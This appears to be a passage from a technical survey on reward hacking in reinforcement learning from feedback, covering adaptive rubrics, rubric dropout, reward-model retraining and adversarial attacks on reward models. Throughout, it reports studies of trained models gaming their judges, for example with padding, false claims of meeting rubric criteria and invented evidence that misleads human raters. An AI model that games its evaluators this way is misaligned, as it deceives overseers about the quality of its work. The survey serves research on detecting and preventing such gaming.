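The list of penalties can also be used to fix the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs, each made of two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original set of roughly 30,000 and retrained the reward model.

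The new reward model picked the preferred reply in 78.61% of test pairs, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When the researchers trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Dynalize found 15 faults in this run, most of them different from the original ones. Many of the original faults involved padding, while the new ones included ending a conversation with a single short word or fragment, such as "Night."

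The almost unchanged test accuracy therefore did not show how well the reward model would hold up in training. A test set measures the average error on ordinary replies, whereas training selects replies that the reward model overrates. Retraining can correct the reward model's errors on the new pairs but leave others that the policy then finds.

The experiment covers one round of retraining on one task, so it does not show that further rounds would fail. Some of the change in the list may also be due to chance. When the researchers trained a policy on longer conversations with the original reward model, the penalties only partly matched the first list, although that run differed in other ways too. The renewed fall in the benchmark score is stronger evidence than the list of new faults. Dynalize still helped when combined with the retrained model, so the two repairs are compatible.

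### Rubrics that change with the policy

In Dynalize, the reward model still defines what a good answer is. Other systems take the whole reward from a rubric and revise that rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model compare eight pairs of outputs for each prompt at every step. One output in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. The language model writes criteria for differences that the rubric misses, then merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. These count towards the reward in the same step.

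They also explain why missing criteria matter. Let $g_U$ be the policy update under the true reward, $g_R$ the update under the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the criteria the rubric leaves out. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to a change in its weights. The more weight the missing criteria carry, the further the update can be from the correct one. The bound assumes that every written criterion is correct and that the judge applies it correctly, so it does not cover the damage from adding a bad criterion.

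This method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 46.4% with fixed rubrics written by people to 55.0%. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose less, from 28.0% to 30.4%. Adding the same general requirements to every prompt instead lowered the uncorrected win rate to 44.4%. Criteria based on what the policy was writing therefore worked better than general requirements.

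*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, a rubric writer runs a search on each question and drafts criteria that stay in place throughout. At every training step, it reads the model's reports and adds criteria that reward good points the rubric misses and penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. Without these additions, average benchmark performance was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

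### Growing rubrics and conflicting criteria

Adding criteria at every step would soon make the judge's list unmanageable. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, warn that adding to a rubric without removing anything makes the judge less accurate and creates conflicts between criteria. For example, a request for thorough explanations can clash with a later penalty for length, and the reward then depends on how the judge resolves the clash.

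Shao and colleagues limit the list by removing added criteria on which all outputs score the same, then keeping those whose scores vary most. This saves judging time but can miss a rare exploit. Scores on a yes-or-no criterion vary most when half of outputs trigger it, with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.1 when only 1% do. The rule therefore favours a criterion only after the exploit has spread, and drops it once the policy stops using the exploit, so nothing penalises the exploit if it returns.

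The system in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) deals with this by making criteria dormant instead of deleting them immediately, and reactivating them if the failure comes back. Dynalize had to rediscover one fault, adding its penalty for overlong stories to the buffer at step 25 and again at step 45.

Rewriting existing criteria improves a rubric without making it longer. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), rubrics stayed at roughly five criteria each, while the share of criteria that specified a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. A judge can check a criterion that states the correct equation more easily than one that requires sound reasoning.

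In Li and colleagues' method, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring output at each step with a reference answer from a stronger model. If the output seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition, and any output that breaks a prohibition gets a reward of zero. Of the methods they compared, only this one kept improving the policy's win rate against the reference answers over 300 steps.

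A veto prevents an exploit from earning reward, however well the answer scores on the rest of the rubric, but it also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a rubric has ten prohibitions and the judge wrongly applies each to 2% of honest answers, independently, about 18% of honest answers receive no reward.

Small wording errors can reverse a criterion's effect. In many rubrics, the judge marks whether a bad behaviour is present and subtracts points if it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) instructs the rubric writer never to phrase such a criterion as a prohibition. If the criterion reads "does not flatter the user", the judge will mark it as true of an honest answer and subtract points. The paper also reports conflicting criteria from applying DR Tulu's method to answers of only a few sentences.

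### Rubric dropout

Randomly changing which criteria count can slow hacking even if nobody has identified an exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step and computes the reward from the rest. For example, a policy might satisfy "well organised" on every prompt by starting each answer with a tidy summary, but it earns reward for this only in steps that include that criterion.

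Let $u_i$ be an output's lead over its group under the full rubric, before any scaling. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the output's lead on that criterion. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the lead $\tilde u_i$ on the remaining criteria has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Suppose one output leads by one point on each of four criteria and another leads by four points on a single criterion. With half of the criteria dropped, both lead by two points on average. The variance of the lead is 1 for the first output and 4 for the second, because the second gets either all four points or none. The training signal is therefore noisier for outputs that depend on one criterion. The researchers offer this as a plausible reason for the method's success but don't claim to have proved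 it.

They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers on separate benchmarks. Dropping about half of the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The best checkpoints were about as good with dropout as without it, so the benefit came from a slower decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best, and dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

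Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria. If three criteria reward the same habit and each is dropped half the time, all three are absent in only one step in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together leaves the habit unrewarded in half of the steps, and this improved results in both subjects.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which outputs differ. In medicine it scored 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, perhaps because outputs differ most on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. This result is a reason for caution about DR Tulu's similar selection rule, but it comes from one run per method, and DR Tulu also adds new criteria.

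Dropout requires no extra judge calls and can run from the first step, so it can slow an exploit that developers are still looking for. It can't correct an error that affects every criterion, such as a judge giving an answer higher scores because the answer praises itself.

### When the judge misses the same errors as the policy

A new instruction helps only if the judge can detect what it describes. Telling a judge to penalise false claims does little if it makes the same factual errors as the policy, and models with similar training data are likely to share some errors.

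*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a weaker judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as a stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or gave credit for discussing a related topic. Replacing a judge with a stronger model is a quick way to get new weights, and here it removed most of the errors but left some of each kind.

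The rubric can be at fault even when the judge applies it well. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, three frontier models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to checking correctness or avoiding faults. Changing the criteria might correct this imbalance, which a better judge cannot do.

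A judge given more evidence can catch some errors it would otherwise miss. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy learned to claim that its answer met the rubric when the requested explanation was missing. The researchers regraded these answers with a prompt that gave no credit for such claims alone and required the judge to quote supporting text. Shao and colleagues give their rubric writer search results, and Li and colleagues give their judge a reference answer. Dynalize's proposer comes from a different developer than the policy, although the judge that applies its penalties is from the policy's model family.

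A judge doesn't always need to be stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B, the model they had trained their policy from, as both judge and rubric writer. Reinforcement learning still improved the average benchmark score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when stronger models filled those roles. Seeing several reports and their sources may have made up for some of Qwen3-8B's weaknesses.

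The policy's own probabilities can also show when a judge has stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving around the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the reference panel's scores peaked, even though the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

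### Keeping scores comparable

Changing the judge can shift every score even if the policy's outputs stay the same. An answer that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.90. If developers add an eleventh criterion that the answer fails, the score drops to 0.82. On a training chart, the drop looks like a decline in quality and could trigger an alarm that tracks average reward.

The shift in scores may not matter within a group. If a new judge turns each score $r$ into $ar+b$, with $a$ positive, the constant $b$ cancels when the group average is subtracted. The factor $a$ also cancels in versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization that divide by the group's standard deviation. But this works only if the same judge scores the whole group. Suppose the old judge gives equally good answers 0.6 and the new one gives them 0.4. If each judge scores half of a group, subtracting the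 average gives the answers scored by the old judge an advantage of 0.1 and the rest −0.1. Yang and colleagues avoid a similar problem by dropping the same criteria for every output in a group.

Scale matters again when the score is one part of a larger reward. If a retrained reward model doubles the differences between answers, a penalty of 0.5 has half its former effect. Baldo and colleagues used the same penalty weight in both tasks, although the average reward late in training was 1.00 in counselling and 12.19 in creative writing without Dynalize, so the penalties may have had quite different effects in the two tasks.

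Scoring a fixed set of saved outputs with the old and new judges would show how the scale has changed and which answers have moved in the ranking. The set should include known exploits, which should fall in the ranking, and good answers, which should not. Developers also need a measure that stays the same when the judge changes. Rezaei and colleagues tracked progress on a fixed set of human-written rubrics that never received the new criteria, and Yang and colleagues always evaluated with the full rubric.

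### Turnaround

Detecting an exploit takes about the same time whether developers edit the judge or retrain it. Dynalize checks every five steps, which is every 50 minutes if a step takes ten minutes. In the earlier growth example, an exploit takes 22 steps to spread from 10% to 50% of outputs, so Dynalize would have about four chances to catch it. But a habit can last indefinitely if the proposer does not recognise it as a fault.

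Changing a judge's instructions is a very fast way to repair it. A language model can draft a penalty or criterion while training continues, and the new wording can apply to the current batch, as in the method of Rezaei and colleagues, or to the next one, as in Dynalize. Engineers can edit a judge's prompt by hand almost as quickly, and the style check that stopped exploits of the Gaia2 judge was one such edit. Validation is the step most likely to be skipped. Scoring 1,000 saved outputs under both the old and new instructions takes about as many judge calls as four of Dynalize's training steps, which is little compute for avoiding a bad criterion that affects every prompt.

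New weights take longer than new instructions because developers first need examples of the error. Baldo and colleagues collected theirs during a 200-step run, which would last about 33 hours at ten minutes per step, and then had to retrain the reward model and start a new policy run. Zhao and colleagues could generate their examples without waiting for the policy to produce them, because they knew that an opening sentence alone was never a correct answer. Developers also have to validate the retrained judge on ordinary decisions as well as the exploit, since retraining can change any of them. Once they have adjusted any penalties and alarms to the new judge's scale, it can take over at the next batch.

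## Retraining reward models on the policy's new outputs

A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those its raters compared, but training moves the policy towards outputs that nobody has compared. Developers can correct this by sampling pairs of outputs from the current policy, having people or a model pick the better one in each pair, retraining the reward model on these choices and resuming policy training. Repeating the loop reduces overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the last. A round with human labels has typically taken about a week. Machine labels allow an update at every training step, but they depend on another way to tell good outputs from bad.

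### What new comparisons teach

When raters compare randomly drawn pairs of the policy's outputs, the reward model learns little about an exploit that very few or nearly all outputs use. A comparison teaches the reward model about the exploit only if exactly one output in the pair uses it. If a share $p$ of outputs use the exploit, this happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. A batch of 1,000 pairs would therefore include about 20 such pairs if 1% of outputs use the exploit, and about 500 if half do. At 99%, the number falls back to about 20, because both outputs use the exploit in nearly every pair.

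Mixing outputs from several versions of the policy helps with the second problem. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues were concerned that reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so they collected comparisons from snapshots taken at different points in training. Meta did something similar for *Llama 2* (2023), taking the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model.

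Bai and colleagues also tested where reward models go wrong by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one of these models and scored its outputs with both. The scores agreed early in training, but later the second reward model gave lower scores than the one used for training. They attributed the gap to having too few comparisons between very good answers. This test needs no new labels, so a team can run it throughout training, but it misses errors that both reward models share.

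Another experiment showed that the choice of outputs matters as well as the number of labels. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of outputs from early models. A second learned from the same number, split equally among outputs from early models, samples that a reward model had ranked best out of several, and outputs from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. Since two of the three sources were new, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the trained policies' outputs.

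### Weekly cycles in 2022 and 2023

Both teams typically repeated the loop every week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In each round, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. They added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models, then trained a new policy instead of continuing with the previous one.

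Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before training each new version, it gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise fall quickly. It also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models.

Comparisons become harder to learn from as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% from best-of-several sampling and 67% from trained policies. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of pairs when the raters thought one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference. A team may therefore need more labels in later rounds to learn as much as it did in the first.

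### How much a refresh can gain

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against a fixed reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used them to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the large one to measure true quality, which rose and fell along the curve

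$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines.

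Suppose developers cover the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The gains then add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of refreshing. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. Refreshing doesn't reduce losses already included in $\alpha$, such as those from random noise in the scores. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of any rise in measured reward comes from noise, however recent the reward model is.

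Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it over several rounds. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. It must fail when the rounds become very short, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains.

Collecting more labels on the starting policy's outputs is a weak substitute for retraining on new ones. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the best achievable gain from $M$ labeled comparisons of the starting policy's outputs grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. In the paper's experiments, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. The measured gains fit this slow growth far better than growth proportional to $M$. The theory assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything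 about their quality, so it does not establish how much better fresh samples would do.

Developers can also reuse the labels they already have. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to outputs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. With this reweighting, the policy kept improving after ordinary training had stalled. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting a reward model trained on older preferences to the latest policy's answers, and reports faster learning. But reweighting cannot correct the score of an exploit that appears in none of the old comparisons.

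### Four rounds with simulated raters

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole loop four times and compared different set-ups. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and models for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the simulated rater chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds.

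| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward given to the policy | Newest reward model, the mean or minimum score of all reward models, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Weights from which the policy starts | The original starting policy, the latest policy, or a mixture of earlier weights | The original starting policy was most reliable |

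The gap between the reward model's scores and the simulated rater's scores shrank each round. In the first round, the simulated rater gave negative scores to policies that moved far from their starting point (a KL divergence above about 200). By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original weights still had positive scores at that distance, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. The first reward model was also trained on 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement came from comparing more recent outputs.

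Using all the comparisons worked even better, partly because the reward model had four times as much data by the last round. Most set-ups gained little after three rounds, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after four. Average scores also hid some of the remaining error. When the researchers compared the full range of scores, the reward model's scores diverged from the simulated rater's again in every round as the policy moved further from its starting point.

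Combining reward models from different rounds helped little with the 70-million-parameter models. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of their scores worked almost as well as training on all the data. Both methods run every past reward model on every output, so they become slower with each round.

The choice of starting weights had a large effect. Policies that continued from the latest weights overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same sampling of comparisons, policies restarted from their original weights improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attributed the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after so much training, which leaves a better reward model with few good alternatives to reinforce.

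Mixing each round's initial weights with its final ones gave steady improvement on average, but it could not fix the runs that had overoptimised most. It worked better with the larger reward model, which may let developers keep more of the earlier training.

Restarting from the original weights in every round removes legitimate progress along with the overoptimisation. The lost progress is small for a policy with 410 million parameters and 6,000 steps of training, but would be large in a long run with a frontier model. Restarting from a recent checkpoint that predates the overoptimisation might be a good compromise, though Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

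### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and the reward model in the same training step. The reward model takes a mathematics question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and scores whether the solution is correct. With a fixed reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, and accuracy on test problems began to collapse. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The table shows the final results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

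| Reward source | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.63% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% |
| Rule-based answer checker alone | 57.55% |
| Reward model updated with Cooper | 58.05% |

Cooper uses no human labels. For each question, it takes a solution from the current policy that the rule-based checker accepts. A helper model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model trains on the pair. In a test of the checker, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, so its approvals are reliable. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions, often because it could not parse an answer in an unusual format. Its rejections are therefore weaker evidence, although Cooper also uses them to confirm that the rewritten solutions are wrong.

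Cooper never uses the policy's own exploits as the bad examples. It probably works because both solutions in a pair share the current policy's style, so the reward model has to distinguish them by whether the answer is right. The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout training, which suggests that the constant updates did not damage it.

However, Cooper beat using the checker alone by only half a point. If a program can verify the answers, a developer can use it as the reward source and avoid the risk of a learned reward model. Cooper would be more useful where a checker reliably recognises some good outputs but misses too many others to be the only reward source.

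*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a faster failure in a video generator. The reward model scores the generator's internal representation of a video before it becomes an image, so small changes to that representation can raise the score directly. With a fixed reward model and no penalty for departing from real videos, the generated videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Adding a penalty slowed the decline, but the reward still rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28.

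The video generator's outputs moved outside the range of the reward model's training data within a few hundred updates. Su and colleagues argue that methods that need new preference labels or repeated rounds of retraining can't keep up. Their own method, CoRe, updates the final layers of the reward model ten times for every generator update. It reuses existing pairs of real videos, one better than the other, and adds a comparison that ranks the better real video above the generator's latest output. No one has to label the new outputs, but the method assumes they are always worse than the better real video.

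Frequent updates alone did not prevent hacking. When the reward model was updated without CoRe's additional constraints, motion first increased and then fell below 20. The resulting videos were almost static, so they scored well on consistency between frames. CoRe stops rewarding a generated video once it scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, and it keeps the generated video's internal features close to those of the real one. With these constraints, motion was still above 80 at step 600. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and its evaluator could also adapt to each other and settle on a form of hacking that is harder to see.

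Language models may not escape as quickly, because they choose discrete words and usually receive no gradient directly from the reward model. So CoRe provides stronger evidence that fast updates need constraints than it does about how much time a language-model team has.

### Training an attacker to find errors

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy reaches them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a check. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the other model's score, the attacker maximises

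$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as $R_1$ stays above the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The researchers set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. This large weight pushes the attacker towards answers that the second model considers very poor. With equal weights, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 16%, probably because the attacker often found answers that both models liked to different degrees.

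The attacks exposed errors in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers with no punctuation. Human judges confirmed that between 79% and 100% of the attacks on each model had succeeded.

To repair the reward model, Adv-RM keeps attacks on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each attack with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labels the attack as worse. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons, retrains the reward model from scratch and attacks it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

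Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training, but their best scores were only slightly higher. Adv-RM therefore lets developers train for longer before reward hacking begins, but it improves the policy little if they stop training at the right moment.

Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. The method also misses any exploit that both reward models score highly. If both favor long or flattering answers, for example, there is no disagreement for the attacker to find.

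### Keeping old exploits in the training data

Retraining the reward model only on the policy's latest outputs can bring an old exploit back. Once the policy stops using the exploit, new comparisons no longer train the reward model to score it low.

The usual protection against forgetting is replay, or keeping old comparisons in the training data. Bai and colleagues mixed old and new comparisons, and Adv-RM adds its attacks to all the data collected before. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, training on all the data worked better than training on only the newest round. Forgetting could explain this result, but so could the larger amount of data, and the researchers did not track whether particular exploits returned.

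Retraining on all past comparisons makes each round of reward-model training longer than the last. A fixed-size sample of them avoids this, but it contains fewer examples of old exploits as new data comes in. Suppose each round adds 1,000 comparisons and the training set stays at 1,000. If 50 comparisons from the first round show an exploit, only about five of them remain by the tenth. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, such a sample did slightly better than the newest data alone. A team could instead keep every comparison that shows a known exploit and sample from the rest.

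The policy can forget useful skills in a similar way. Meta trained the third version of its chat model only on the best answers from the second, and the new model was worse at writing rhymes. Meta then trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier rounds, which fixed the problem.

### Putting reward models on the same scale

Retraining a reward model, like changing a judge, can move every score up or down. To keep scores comparable, Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. The starting policy is a good reference because it never changes. If a team instead set the current policy's average to zero after every retraining, the scores would no longer show its progress.

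The spread of scores can change too. Gao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the scores by a constant chosen so that the predicted preference probabilities match known ones. For example, if responses that score two points higher are preferred 73% of the time, instead of the 88% that the formula predicts, halving all the scores fixes the mismatch. This correction matters when developers average several reward models, since the one with the widest spread would otherwise have the most influence on the average.

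### Turnaround

Most of the difference in turnaround comes from the labels.

| Method | Source of new labels | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues; *Llama 2* | Human raters | About a week |
| Wolf and colleagues | A larger reward model | About 9 hours, including a new policy run |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Attacks assumed to be worse than ordinary answers | About 16 hours, before the policy run |
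| Hong and colleagues | An answer checker and a helper model | One training step |
| Su and colleagues | Existing human comparisons, with new outputs assumed to be worse | One training step |

A weekly refresh happens whether or not anyone has detected an exploit, but it corrects the exploit only if raters notice it when they compare outputs. In the earlier growth example, an exploit takes over in much less than a week, so human labels usually come too late for the current policy run unless the team pauses it. They can still correct the reward for the next run.

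Machine labels remove most of this delay. With 8-billion-parameter models, a round of Adv-RM takes about 12 hours to train the attacker and 4 hours to train the reward model. The policy would complete 96 ten-minute steps in that time, so Adv-RM is too slow for an exploit that has already reached 1% of outputs and is better used before policy training starts. Cooper and CoRe can respond within a step, but each relies on a checker that many tasks lack or an assumption that many tasks don't meet.

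Validation is difficult because test accuracy poorly predicts how well a reward model will hold up in training, as Baldo and colleagues found. Adv-RM raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, only from 83.3% to 84.0%, yet it delayed hacking considerably. A new attack or a trial policy run is more informative, but each takes about 12 hours at the scale of the Adv-RM experiments. Methods that update at every step leave no time for such a test, so the team has to track the reward model's accuracy and the policy's true quality during training.

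Policy training resumes immediately when the policy and reward model update together. If the reward model is retrained separately, restarting from the original policy is the most reliable option in the available evidence, but it adds the time of a full policy run. That run took about 12 hours for Bukharin and colleagues and would take much longer for a frontier model.

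## When the same fallible raters label the new data

Fresh comparisons correct a reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but not the raters' own mistakes about which answer is better. If people prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one, the next reward model will learn the same preference from those people's new labels, with more confidence. Whether this happens depends on how large the raters' error is, whether they share it, and what they can find out before they choose.

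### Noise and bias

Suppose a rater gives output $x$ the score

$$h(x) = q(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q(x)$ is the output's true quality, $b(x)$ is the raters' average error in judging it, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that varies between ratings. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent ratings has mean $q(x) + b(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$. Quadrupling the number of ratings halves the typical noise in the average but doesn't change the bias $b(x)$.

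Suppose an honest answer is worth 1.0 and raters judge it correctly. A persuasive wrong answer is worth 0.2, but raters overrate it by 1.2 and so see it as worth 1.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 0.4 lead means they prefer the wrong answer about 60% of the time. Unbiased raters would prefer it 31% of the time.

With few labels, a team would be unsure which answer raters prefer. The majority favours the wrong answer about 75% of the time with 11 comparisons, about 98% with 101, and almost always with 1,001. Retraining on more of these labels therefore turns an uncertain score into a confident preference for the wrong answer.

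The result would pass the usual validation, because the held-out comparisons come from the same raters. On this pair, a reward model that has learned the raters' bias agrees with them 60% of the time, while one that ranked by true quality would agree only 40% of the time.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that, in the ideal case, training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy multiplies the odds of one output against another by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors higher reward. If the persuasive answer starts at 10% of outputs and $\beta$ is 10, its 0.4 lead in reward multiplies its odds by 55, raising its share to 86%. The raters' average score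 rises from 1.04 to 1.34, while average true quality falls from 0.92 to 0.31.

Sampling from the current policy makes this problem worse, although it helps when only the reward model is wrong. When 10% of outputs use the persuasive style, 18% of random pairs contain one persuasive answer and one honest answer. Raters choose wrongly in 60% of those pairs, so about 11% of all labels favour the exploit. When half of outputs use the style, about 30% of labels favour it. When 86% use it, most pairs contain two persuasive wrong answers, and the labels mainly train the reward model to prefer the more convincing one.

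A policy can also skew its own labels when raters don't like the bad habit itself. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, chose those answers for their quality, as people did in a separate survey. The reward model learned to reward the word, and the trained policy used it in nearly every answer. Relabelling and retraining made little difference in the second and third rounds. They curbed the habit in the fourth and fifth, but by the fifth the answers were also improving more slowly. The researchers built in the link between the word and quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise naturally.

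### Whether training makes raters less accurate

In the best-known experiment with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the question-answering model against one of two reward models, and rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

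People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements. In the table, false approvals are the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

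| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this question-answering task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest programming tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly improved. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

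Wen and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on these judgements, so they did not test a full refresh. But a refresh would have collected these judgements, and the raters would have approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers to questions about passages.

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the passages. The policy therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could gain reward only by sounding correct. When they reran the original setup, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

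Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version that used the general reward model, this time with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The older model or the lack of reasoning may therefore also have contributed to the earlier fall. They did not rerun the other two settings or the human study.

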